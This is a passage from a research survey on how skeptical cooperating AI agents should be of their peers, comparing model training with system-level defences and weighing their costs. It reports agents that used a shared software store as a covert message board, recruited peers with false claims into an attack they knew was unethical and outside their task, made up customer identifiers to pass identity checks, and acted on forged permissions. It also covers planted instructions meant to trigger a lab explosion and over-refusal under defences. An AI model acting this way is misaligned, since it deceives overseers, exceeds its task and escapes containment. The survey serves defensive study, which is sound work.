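Some agents persuaded others to risk failing their own tasks in experiments for the group. One recruiter told its target that the target had no score left to lose, a claim that depended on the same false belief. It added that the target's help would save hundreds, and ended with "please honor commit".

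The attack itself spread faster. After one agent posted a way in and another reproduced it, hundreds stopped their own work. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours, over 90% soon joined, though some may have joined only briefly. METR reports that they recognised the attack was unethical and outside their task. They joined because they thought it would help the board's research and were generally inclined to help their peers. Robinson and colleagues' example of the agent that took another's "GO" as authorisation shows the same influence in a single exchange.

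These counts are approximate because METR had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents that it describes as often unreliable, and because its data lacked a small part of the communication.

A filter for false claims might have stopped the belief about the scorer, if it had access to information about how OpenAI scored the test. It would have stopped few of the other messages, because much of what the agents told one another was true, including the reports that the attack was working, and assignments and pleas for help are neither true nor false. Preventing such assignments and pleas requires a rule about who may ask whom for what.

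Closing the board would have stopped all of it, but also any honest exchange. OpenAI wants its agents isolated in most training and testing, but in some settings it lets them delegate work and talk to one another. Its technical report concludes that communication between agents is "not inherently problematic". The report also shows how hard it is to close a channel once agents have reason to want one. On June 27, monitoring staff linked unusual activity to the first board but advised that the test didn't need to stop. The leaders responsible for incident response didn't yet understand what the messages meant.

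## What does skepticism cost in useful collaboration?

Most defences against false claims also block some true ones, and checking a claim takes time and money even when it is true. These losses vary a lot between methods. In *Multi-Agent Security Tax* (Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues, 2025), simulated agents accepted 52% of harmless but unusual requests after a warning to beware of suspicious messages, down from 87%. The share didn't fall when each agent instead received a false memory of having refused a malicious request.

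Skepticism can cost a team in at least four ways.

| Cost | In the billing team | How researchers measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct help refused | The coding agent ignores a true report of a failed test | Receptivity, or the share of harmless requests that agents accept |
| Extra calls and delay | Another agent reruns every test | Tokens, model calls and time, compared with a team that has no check |
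| Tasks left undone | A blocked agent finds no other way to finish | Share of tasks completed with the defence switched on |
| Lost chances to learn | The coding agent runs every test itself and never finds out how good the testing agent is | Total cost over several tasks, compared with the best possible choices |

The first of these drawbacks is lower Receptivity, which Hussain and Nielbo found when they tested skeptical instructions. The other three depend largely on when an agent decides to check.

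### When a check is worth buying

A check pays only if its result could change what the agent does, and if the change saves more than the check costs:

value of a check = expected loss when choosing without it − expected loss when choosing after seeing its result

Suppose an agent receives a function from a peer. It loses nothing if it uses a working function, 20 points if it uses a faulty one, and 5 points if it rewrites the function. Without a check, the agent should use the function if the chance of a fault is below 25%, because at 25% the expected loss from using it is 25% × 20 = 5 points, the same as from rewriting it. A perfect check always reveals whether the function is faulty, while a weak one flags 60% of faulty functions and 40% of sound ones.

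| Chance of a fault | Best choice without a check | Value of a perfect check | Value of a weak check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Use it | 0.15 | 0 |
| 10% | Use it | 1.50 | 0 |
| 25% | Either | 3.75 | 0.75 |
| 50% | Rewrite it | 2.50 | 0 |
| 90% | Rewrite it | 0.50 | 0 |

At a 10% chance of a fault, using the function unchecked loses 2 on average. With a perfect check, the agent rewrites the function only in the 10% of cases where it is faulty. This lowers the average loss to 0.5, so the check saves 1.5. The weak check moves the chance of a fault to 14% if it flags the function and 7% if it doesn't. Both are below 25%, the point above which rewriting is better, so the agent uses the function either way and the check doesn't help, even if running it takes no effort. The weak check helps only when the chance of a fault beforehand is between about 18% and 33%.

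Chu and Huang give an example of a check that is worth less than its price. An archive team relies on a junior source for counterexamples and can test that source first for 0.30, but the test would reduce the team's expected later losses by only 0.046. If the team skips the test and chooses well afterwards, its expected total cost is 10.009, compared with 10.262 if it buys the test. Six of the seven models they tried bought it. One of them, Gemini 3.8 Flash, saw the source pass and then made the best choices, so no one could tell from its later decisions that it had wasted the fee.

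### Seven models against the best policy

That example comes from a benchmark of 324 scenarios in 23 categories of joint work, such as reviewing a plan, dividing up jobs or responding to alarms. In each scenario, a model decides three times in a row whether to rely on a partner, check it, help it or do without it. The rules specify the partner's chance of success and all the costs, so software can list every possible sequence of choices and outcomes and calculate which choice has the lowest expected cost at each point.

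In one scenario, an agent has three jobs, and the first and third are the same kind of work. For each kind, the partner has a 70% chance of being good at it, and it succeeds 90% of the time if it is good and 30% if it isn't. Delegating to the partner is free, but a failure costs 4 on the first job, 8 on the second and 12 on the third. The agent can instead use a backup that always succeeds, at a cost of 1.8, 2.6 and 3.5 respectively, but this shows nothing about the partner. After the first job, a software change may alter how good the partner is at that kind of work.

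Delegating the first job has an expected cost of 1.12, which is lower than the backup's, and it also gives the agent evidence about the third job. If the partner succeeds, delegating the third job has an expected cost of 3.18, less than the backup's 3.5. If the partner fails, that expected cost rises to 5.88, and the agent should use the backup. Without evidence from the first job, the agent should use the backup for the third at a cost of 3.5, so the evidence saves 0.23 on average. The second job's outcome is irrelevant to the third, so an agent would be wrong to switch to the backup because of a failure there.

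The table shows the percentage of scenarios in which each model made all three decisions optimally. The other columns are counts from subsets of the scenarios.

| Model | All three optimal (%) | Needless tests bought, of 32 | Useful tests skipped, of 42 | Paid a little more now to learn, of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 81.5 | 26 | 0 | 12 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 77.8 | 5 | 2 | 9 |
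| GPT-6 Luna | 74.7 | 13 | 4 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 62.3 | 29 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58.3 | 21 | 8 | 0 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 56.5 | 14 | 5 | 3 |

At least one current model, GPT-5.6 Sol, can do this almost perfectly when it has the numbers. DeepSeek's and Qwen's scores partly reflect formatting, because an answer the software couldn't read counted as an error and ended the scenario. Many of the errors were also small. Even Haiku's choices were, on average, worse than the best option by only 8% of the gap between the best and worst options.

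In 74 scenarios, models could pay to test one of two partners before work began, and one partner might later be replaced. The models bought 108 of a possible 224 needless tests but skipped only 21 of 294 useful ones. Of the 108 needless tests they bought, 107 were of the partner that would stay. Evidence about that partner remains valid for longer, so the models picked the more sensible of the two tests, but they did not work out whether either was worth the fee. In 61 of the 108 cases, the chosen test would have had no value even if it had been free.

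Counting checks therefore says little about whether an agent's trust is calibrated. Haiku bought 21 tests it didn't need and skipped 8 it did.

Models could also respond to evidence in the right direction and still be too cautious. Chu and Huang gave each model 36 pairs of histories that differed in what the partner had done. In one pair, the best choice was an ordinary contract after a success and a more expensive performance contract after a failure. Gemini and Sonnet chose the performance contract after the success and a guaranteed contract after the failure. They were right to buy more protection after the failure, but both times they bought more than they needed.

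### What an agent doesn't find out

An agent that always protects itself may never learn how good its partner is. In the scenarios in the table's last column, the best first choice leads to a slightly worse result at first but gives the agent useful information about its partners.

In one case, an agent can follow one adviser's route or reserve routes from two advisers. Reserving both has an expected immediate cost of 1.837, compared with 1.860 for a single route, but the agent learns only that at least one route worked, not which. Over all three decisions, the expected cost is 9.282 if the agent starts by reserving both and 8.681 if it starts by following one. Reserving both therefore saves 0.023 on the first decision but raises the total expected cost by about 0.60.

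Sonnet took the immediate saving in 14 of the 15 scenarios, and Haiku took it in all 15. For seven of the scenarios, Chu and Huang also had a matching version that sold the same kind of information as an explicit audit. In those seven, Sonnet always bought the audit but never chose the informative way of dividing the work. This matters because an agent usually gives up the least to get information during routine cooperation.

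Knowing the partner's reliability didn't solve the problem either. Chu and Huang gave the models the exact probabilities implied by the evidence in 24 scenarios. In matched decisions, GPT-6 Luna corrected four of its six errors but made three new ones, and Haiku corrected six of eight but made five new ones. Trust weights and calibrated confidence are similar numbers, so an agent may also need help turning them into a decision.

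The benchmark ran each scenario once per model. It also provides probabilities that a working agent would have to estimate, so errors may be more common in practice. The benchmark stops after three decisions. In a longer collaboration, early evidence is useful more often, so a test that doesn't seem worthwhile here is more often worth running.

Suspicion can also last longer than it should. *Trust Between AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) measured trust by how often an agent paid to verify its partner's answer. Each check cost a coin, and skipping one risked a fatal wrong answer. Agents checked a partner with a record of correct answers far less often than one with no record, but a single early failure largely prevented this saving. Caution after a failure is reasonable, but a good partner whose one mistake comes early could cost the agent a coin per answer for a long time afterwards.

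### Extra calls and unfinished tasks

Before seeking help, an agent has to judge whether help would improve its answer. In *LLMs Can Predict Failure Risk, But Struggle to Predict Which Collaboration Protocol*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested a direct answer, repeated self-correction, a planner-executor-reviewer team, and a group discussion on every problem. After the direct answer, they asked a model how likely that answer was to be wrong. A failed answer got a higher risk score than a correct one about 88% of the time.

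The same score was much worse at predicting which kind of help would work. On a measure where 1 is perfect, it reached 0.77 for whether any collaboration would help, but 0.17 for the team with a reviewer and 0.10 for the discussion. Part of that drop may reflect how rarely a problem needs one particular kind of help, because the measure is lower for rare events. Fixed cautious rules led to too few requests for help, while models that chose for themselves often asked for too much. A system that knew in hindsight which of the four methods would succeed on each problem would raise the share of problems solved by 23 to 58 percentage points over direct answers alone. Some of that gap is probably luck, since four attempts have more chances to succeed than one.

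Either kind of check, on a peer's claims or on an agent's own actions, can also leave work unfinished if it blocks an agent that can't recover. Most checks in this report concern peers' claims, but *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) studied a verifier that checks actions before the agent carries them out. The agents handled airline bookings and retail orders. In the strictest version, one copy of a small model planned, another acted, and a third checked each action against the company's rules. A blocked agent could revise its action up to three times per turn.

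The verifier blocked up to 94% of the actions that broke the rules. The design used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens as a single agent working without checks. After a block, at most 21% of tasks still succeeded, and almost none of the harder retail tasks did. The verifier didn't cause all of these failures, since agents probably propose forbidden actions more often on tasks they can't do anyway. In most settings, agents succeeded at fewer than 5% of all tasks without breaking a rule. Many of the apparent successes, which a plain success rate would have counted, came from agents that made up customer identifiers to get past the identity check.

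### Warnings and vaccines

Peigné and colleagues simulated a chemistry laboratory run by seven agents, including a manager and an engineer that controlled the robot. Once the team had started work, they sent one of the other five agents a malicious instruction meant to make the robot set off an explosion. An agent that believed the instruction often passed it on in its own words. A run counted as safe if there was no explosion. The researchers ran each of 12 malicious prompts three times for each defence on each of five OpenAI models.

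There were four defences, two instructions and two "vaccines". The passive instruction told agents to beware of suspicious messages, and the active one also told them to stop such messages from spreading. The vaccines put a false memory at the start of an agent's history. In the passive vaccine, the agent remembered refusing a malicious request, and in the active one it also remembered warning its colleagues. The remembered requests, such as a demand to send the laboratory's microscope to a certain address, had nothing to do with explosions.

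To measure how much skepticism reduces useful collaboration, the researchers took 30 agents that had each exchanged seven messages, added a defence, and sent them harmless but odd requests. The table gives averages in percent.

| Defence | Runs that stayed safe | Harmless odd requests accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7 | 87.1 |
| Passive instruction | 87.2 | 52.3 |
| Active instruction | 87.8 | 60.7 |
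| Passive vaccine | 83.3 | 87.5 |
| Active vaccine | 90.0 | 87.6 |

The instructions and the active vaccine produce similar safety results, with differences within the margin of error. Their acceptance rates for harmless requests, shown in the second column, differ clearly. With GPT-4o (the August 2024 version), every run was safe under the active instruction, but acceptance of harmless requests fell from 91.7% to 16.7%. The passive vaccine also made every run safe, and acceptance stayed at 91.7%.

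Perhaps the vaccine works better because it shows the agent what a malicious request looks like, while an agent told to beware of suspicious messages will also reject requests that are merely strange. The experiment didn't test this explanation. Results also varied a lot by model. The passive vaccine didn't make GPT-4o mini safer, since it stayed safe in half its runs with or without the vaccine, and the instructions made GPT-3.5 less safe.

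A later survey, *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), reports the same figures as the original: a rise in safe runs from 76.7% to 90.0% and acceptance of about 87%. It also says that vaccines outperform instructions on both security and helpfulness, but omits the instructions' results. On security, only the active vaccine outperformed the instructions, and the passive one kept fewer runs safe than either instruction did.

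The models and attacks are old. Accepting odd requests is only a rough measure of collaboration, and nobody measured whether the laboratory got its research done. A vaccine is also a false memory, which would be awkward in a system designed to let agents trust only memories backed by a genuine record.

### More trust, more exposure

An agent that trusts a peer can also tell it too much. In *The Trust Paradox in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025) had one agent, the guardian, protect secret information while another asked it for help. For example, a project manager might need the total cost of a team's salaries but not each person's pay. The researchers set the guardian's trust in the other agent to 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9, and adjusted how strictly it checked requests and how much detail it gave. They ran 1,488 conversations across 19 scenarios and four models, and measured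 exposure, the share of conversations in which the guardian revealed more than the task required.

They tested two remedies. One splits the secret among several guardians, so a requester needs pieces from more than one. The other adds a supervising agent that coaches the guardian and checks its answers against a privacy policy before they go out.

| Model and remedy | Exposure at trust 0.1 (%) | At 0.5 | At 0.9 |
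|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, none | 12 | 42 | 50 |
| DeepSeek, split secret | 21 | 30 | 39 |
| DeepSeek, supervisor | 10 | 33 | 40 |
| Llama 3 8B, none | 5 | 22 | 71 |
| Llama 3 8B, split secret | 15 | 25 | 38 |
| Llama 3 8B, supervisor | 9 | 24 | 36 |

Exposure rose with trust for all four models. Both remedies reduced it at high trust, by about a fifth for DeepSeek and about half for Llama. Splitting the secret increased exposure at low trust. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the extra messages between guardians, some of which their scoring counts as slight exposure.

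The other half of the paradox, that higher trust improves task success, has much weaker support. Xu and colleagues say that it does, and that the remedies didn't materially reduce task success. But the success rates they quote for Llama (5%, 22% and 71%) are identical to its exposure rates, and the graph they cite for them shows exposure. They report no separate success rates, so the study shows that trust increases exposure but doesn't establish that it improves task success.

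The study's strictest scoring can count useful help as harm. In one scenario, a warehouse full of gold is on fire, and the manager can't move the gold alone. An employee offers to help but needs the password, which the manager must keep secret. Giving the employee the password counts as exposure, even though refusing could bankrupt the company. A one-time code or a door that the manager opens remotely would avoid this choice.

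### What a fair evaluation reports

An evaluation needs to count refused help and harm in the same units. Peigné and colleagues count explosions per run but refusals per request, so a reader can't add the two as they can add Resistance and Receptivity. Sah and colleagues provide a good model for scoring tasks, which they split into success within the rules, success that broke the rules, and failure. An evaluation can report all three with and without the defence, both under attack and in normal work. It should also compare the defence with an agent that ignores its peers and an agent that accepts everything, because a defence that does worse than either isn't worth running.

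An evaluation should report these results together with the tokens the defence uses, the delay it adds, and what happens to the work it refuses. Paying a person to handle each blocked refund may cost far more than the tokens. If agents will work together for a long time, the test should last long enough for them to learn about one another.

Finally, evaluators should report how often bad input occurs, because that rate affects whether a defence is worthwhile. Suppose one in 100 unusual requests is malicious, and treat the laboratory's rates as if they applied to single requests, which is only roughly true. The passive instruction then stops about 0.1 more malicious requests per 100 and refuses about 34 more harmless ones. The instruction is worthwhile only if one malicious success does more than about 330 times as much damage as one refusal. An explosion might well do that much damage, but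 a wrong answer to a quiz question wouldn't. If one request in ten is malicious, the threshold falls to about 30 times.

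## Should skepticism be built into the model or the system around it?

The evidence favours dividing the work between the model, which is better at judging what a message means, and the software around it, which is better at limiting the damage when that judgement fails. Few studies test both on the same messages, so this conclusion comes from comparing separate experiments.

### The two positions

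One argument for training skepticism into a model is that it stays with the model wherever it is deployed. Some systems may have no signatures, inspector or trust scores, leaving habits learned in training as the only protection. Training can also prepare a model for requests nobody foresaw. No rule is likely to mention a polite message asking the coding agent to paste the customer list into a public test log, but a model can still recognize the request as improper. According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, which means manipulating people by deception. A filter that looks for suspicious wording would often miss them.

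But training does not guarantee well-calibrated skepticism. Agents trained with PROVE still approved about half the faulty work when the log could be sent. Copies of one model also share its weaknesses. Training can also make agents worse at ordinary tasks. *The Autonomy Tax* (Li and Zhao, 2026) tested models trained to resist planted instructions on 97 agent tasks and 1,000 attack prompts. On harmless tasks, these models sometimes refused or produced invalid actions before they had read any outside content, and simple attacks still often succeeded.

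The case for building skepticism into the system is that a designer can inspect a software rule, and the rule holds whatever the model believes. Alice's $200 refund limit, for example, applies even if someone persuades the payments agent to pay more. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) argues that a model shouldn't be the only barrier, because permission would then depend on how the model interprets a message. Adding a second model as a guard helps, but attackers can craft messages that get past both.

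Rules cover only what someone can specify. *Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira and Iqbal, 2026) instead learns its limits from an agent's earlier legitimate runs. Before each action, it compares the sequence of actions and the sources of the values with those runs. It then checks sensitive values against a list of known ones and passes unclear cases to a language model. On two benchmarks of planted instructions, it blocked 94.3% of attacks that would otherwise have succeeded and allowed 95.1% of harmless runs. But it doesn't cover attacks that change only what an agent says, such as an email that makes it write a wrong summary. Agents in a debate only exchange text, so limits on actions can't protect them.

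System rules also require control of the deployment. That control can fail, as it did when OpenAI's agents used a shared software store as a message board. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that such failures don't prove containment is impossible. That is true, but a designer still has to find every such channel before the agents do.

### One model in thirteen arrangements

A team's structure affects how well a model's own caution works. In *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*, Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026) gave harmful requests to GPT-4o working alone and in 12 team arrangements. The attacker was the user and all the agents were honest, but the study is relevant to skepticism because many agents received their part of the harmful task from other agents.

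In a star, a coordinator splits the task and gives instructions to the other agents. In a chain, each agent passes its output to the next. In a mesh, the agents talk directly to one another and all see the goal. The table shows the percentage of harmful tasks completed in three settings, and the percentage of harmless browser tasks completed.

| Arrangement | Harmful, browser | Harmful, code | Harmful, desktop | Harmless, browser |
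|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 10.0 | 9.4 | 4.5 | 92.9 |
| Star, one executor | 5.0 | 14.4 | 2.3 | 83.3 |
| Star, two specialists | 38.0 | 25.6 | 4.5 | 95.2 |
| Star, four specialists | 31.0 | 17.5 | 9.1 | 97.6 |
| Chain, four specialists | 16.0 | 42.5 | 15.9 | 95.2 |
| Mesh, four specialists | 7.0 | 20.6 | 13.6 | 81.0 |

On the browser tasks, the star with two specialists completed 3.8 times as many harmful tasks as a single agent, and slightly more harmless ones. A specialist told to fill in one field can't tell what the field is for. The mesh was safer but completed fewer harmless tasks. When its agents could see each other's full history, it completed 97.6% of the harmless tasks and 8% of the harmful ones.

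No arrangement was safest in every setting. The chain was worst for code, perhaps because its order of design, coding, review and testing makes a harmful request look like an ordinary specification. Full history helped the mesh in the browser but raised its harmful completions on the desktop from 13.6% to 18.2%, a difference of only two of the 44 harmful tasks.

The choice of model mattered about as much as the arrangement. GPT-5.4 completed at most 3% of the harmful browser tasks in any arrangement and none of the harmful code tasks. Qwen3-VL went from 9% alone to 40% with two specialists. Hagag and colleagues credit safety training for the difference, which is plausible, but these models also differ in size and general ability. The study didn't test monitors, guardrails or policy checks, so it can't show how much protection they would add.

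An attacker may do more damage by compromising some positions in a team of agents than others. *Train Locally, Learn Together* (2026) measured how often teams without safety training for their roles complied with harmful requests. In a chain, compromising the agent that solves the problem raised the rate from 17.6% to 42.8%, while compromising the verifier changed it less. In a hierarchy, compromising the agent that combines the others' work raised the rate from 19.5% to 52.8%. The paper concludes that every role needs training, because nobody knows which one an attacker will compromise. A system designer could also use these figures to decide which position to guard most closely.

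### Turning trust into permissions

In *Trust-Gated Capability Control*, Nipu, Mitra and colleagues (2026) propose software that takes away an agent's permissions as trust in it falls. It gives each agent five scores, for the reliability of its claims (which they call epistemic trust), cooperation, keeping to its role, accountability to others and compliance with the organisation's rules.

1. Each score comes from repeated checks that the agent passes or fails. In the authors' simulation, a failure counts three times as much as a pass, and old results gradually fade. An agent that passes 90% of checks settles at 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 3 × 0.1) = 0.75, and one that passes 30% at about 0.13.
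2. A low score reduces any score that depends on it. For each prerequisite, the software multiplies the dependent score by 1 − c × (1 − prerequisite's score), where c is between 0 and 1 and sets how strong the dependence is.
3. The software combines the five results into one number:

composite trust = (weighted average of each result to the power p)^(1/p)

Here p is negative, which pulls the composite towards the lowest result. The weights shift towards whichever kind of trust has recently caused the most harm.

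4. An agent may use a tool only while its composite trust, and each individual score that the tool requires, stay above set thresholds. The software repeats this test at every step.

Suppose an agent starts confidently stating falsehoods but remains pleasant to work with. The example below uses the simulation's p of −6 and check results, equal weights, and a c of 0.5 between epistemic trust and each of the other four scores.

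| | Honest agent | Compromised agent |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemic trust | 0.75 | 0.13 |
| Cooperation | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| Each of the other three | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Plain average | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| Composite trust | 0.67 | 0.16 |

At the simulation's threshold of 0.55, the compromised agent would keep its tools under a plain average but lose them under the composite. The main theorem shows more generally that if epistemic trust falls to δ, composite trust can't exceed δ × (smallest weight)^(1/p), however cooperative the agent seems. In the example, this limit is 1.31 × δ.

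The proof assumes that every kind of trust has an informative check, that the designer knows which scores depend on which others, and that someone has set suitable thresholds. The first assumption is the hardest to meet, since most of the other methods lack a check that reliably exposes confident falsehoods. An attacker that passes the checks also keeps its access to tools.

Nipu and colleagues tested the design only in a numerical simulation of one agent, with random check results and no language model. The composite stayed within its proven bounds in all 20,000 random cases, as the mathematics guarantees. The compromised agent lost its permission after 3.1 steps on average. Under the paper's update rule, epistemic trust would typically have fallen only from 0.75 to about 0.7 in that time. The composite must therefore have been close to the threshold before the attack, so an honest agent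 with a few unlucky checks might lose its tools too. Nipu and colleagues don't report how often that happened.

### Choosing among ten answers

The rule for combining agents' answers can also determine whether an attack succeeds. In *Securing Multi-Agent Systems by Design*, Wang, Chen and Gong (2026) built teams in which a manager split a task and gave each part to a group of ten agents. Two agents in one group were malicious. The attack drafted their answers, tested them on a copy of the system and revised them over up to 15 rounds.

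Five existing rules were vulnerable to the attack, including having the manager summarise all the answers and picking the most confident answer. The attack succeeded up to 100% of the time when the attacker knew the honest answers, the rule and the manager's model. Even an attacker that knew none of these made the summarising manager get 61% of the news tasks wrong.

Wang and colleagues' own rule, SecMAS, compares embeddings of the agents' answers instead of using a model to judge them. It scores each answer by adding up its similarity to its closest neighbours, then selects the answer with the highest score. With ten agents and two assumed to be malicious, it counts six neighbours. Suppose honest answers have a similarity of 0.9 to one another, the two malicious answers are identical, and the similarity between honest and malicious answers is 0.5. An honest answer scores 6 × 0.9 = 5.4, and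 a malicious one scores 1 + 5 × 0.5 = 3.5.

SecMAS cut the success of every attack to nearly zero, including attacks designed against it. Without an attack, it scored about 0.89 for quality, similar to the other rules. It still worked when three of ten agents were malicious, but it failed when the designer assumed one malicious agent and there were two. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend assuming a number just below half the group.

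They also prove a lower bound, but it is loose. If every honest answer has a similarity above 0.95 to the correct one, the theorem guarantees only that the chosen answer's similarity will be above 0.49. The measured results are much better.

SecMAS's rule depends on most agents being honest and correct. If most of them are copies of one model with the same misconception, SecMAS will choose their shared mistake and discard a lone correct answer. The tests rarely exposed this weakness because the teams were almost never wrong without an attack. The rule also needs several agents for each subtask, which multiplies the number of model calls.

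### What developers tell their models

OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes Claude, publish descriptions of how their models should behave and use them in training. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) instructs models to follow a chain of command, which OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes as a framework for deciding which instructions apply. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on an earlier version, gives the order as platform, developer, user and then guidelines, with models ignoring untrusted data by default. Another commentary, *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, quotes a rule from the first version that models should treat any instructions inside quoted text, attached files or tool outputs as information, not orders. Under that rule, a peer's message that arrives as a tool output has no authority of its own. If the message asks for a refund on order 81, the payments agent should treat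 it as information about what the peer requested and has no obligation to issue the refund.

In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) describe the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends for Claude, and write that the document plays a crucial role in training. Anthropic names three kinds of principal, the parties Claude works for: Anthropic, the operators who build on its models, and end users. A peer agent isn't a principal just because it is on the same team. By this reading, a peer's request should count only as far as a principal has given it authority.

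These rules determine whose instructions to follow but not whose claims to believe, so the coding agent still has to decide whether to trust a report that the leap-year test failed. Models can also break written rules, as GPT-5.6 Sol did when it sometimes acted on Zhang's forged permission.

### A peer nobody controls

Suppose a supplier's agent tells the billing team's coding agent that invoices dated 29 February now fall due a day later. The team's owner can't retrain the supplier's agent and has no record of its reliability. SecMAS would have only one answer to work with, and Proof-Carrying Messages would need a signer that both companies trust. A plain signature would confirm only who sent the message.

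Most of the judgement therefore falls to the coding agent's model. Persuasion-Balanced Training won't help much here, since both dates are plausible, but a habit of looking for the signed contract would help.

The owner still controls the system that receives the message, and can let the message change a draft but require a person's approval before any live invoice changes. If a customer runs the same model in other software without that approval step, the only protection left is the model's training.

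### A trusted peer and an irreversible action

Suppose the release agent, which is right 98% of the time, asks the coding agent to delete the old invoice database. Checking with a person first costs $1 of their time, and a wrong deletion costs $100,000. The coding agent should check unless the risk of a wrong deletion is below 1 in 100,000.

One in 50 of the release agent's requests is wrong, so the coding agent could skip asking only if it let through fewer than 1 in 2,000 of the wrong ones. To show this with 95% confidence, a developer would need to test about 6,000 wrong requests, and the model would have to catch every one. GPT-5.4's clean record on 160 harmful code tasks in any one arrangement rules out only failure rates above about 1.9% at the same confidence level.

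A software rule requiring a fresh record of human approval for every deletion avoids this problem. Trust-Gated Capability Control would protect less well here, because the peer's good track record makes its request dangerous. The designer would have to set a deletion threshold that no trust score could reach.

The rule can still miss the same damage done another way, such as a script that overwrites every invoice with a blank page. A model that understands the database's purpose might notice this, and might also check whether anyone still uses the database before interrupting a person.

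### Dividing the work

The model is better suited to interpreting messages, looking for evidence and deciding when to ask questions, while the system is better suited to enforcing who may request what and stopping irreversible actions. The system should also show agents enough of the task to judge their part in it, since the specialist agents in Hagag and colleagues' work couldn't object to a goal they didn't see. Combining PROVE with Proof-Carrying Messages would divide the work this way, but neither study tested the two together.

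Two layers of protection help most when they fail on different messages. Suppose a trained model accepts 20% of harmful requests and a software check lets 10% through. Together they let through 2% if their failures are unrelated, but 10% if the model accepts every harmful request that passes the check. With a guard that runs on the same model as the agent it protects, the combined rate is likely to be nearer 10%. Adding a second layer also blocks more useful requests. If each layer allows 90% of them, both together allow about 81%, which is a reason to keep the strictest checks for actions that could do serious harm.

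*PIPETTE* (2026) comes closest to comparing the two approaches directly. It tests trained models and added safeguards on the same two benchmarks, but it tests the trained models mainly with attacks that adapt to the defence, and the safeguards with the benchmarks' built-in attacks. Its planted instructions also arrive through tools, not from other agents. It cites earlier studies in which trained models stopped nearly all fixed attacks, a result that is hard to reconcile with Li and Zhao's finding that simple attacks often succeed.

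A direct comparison would need four versions of one team, two with an ordinary model and two with a trained one, with system limits on one team in each pair. All four would face the same peers, some right, some mistaken and some hostile, and the researchers would measure Resistance, Receptivity and task completion. They would also need to repeat the test with several team structures, because the effect of a structure in Hagag and colleagues' study depended on both the model and the task.
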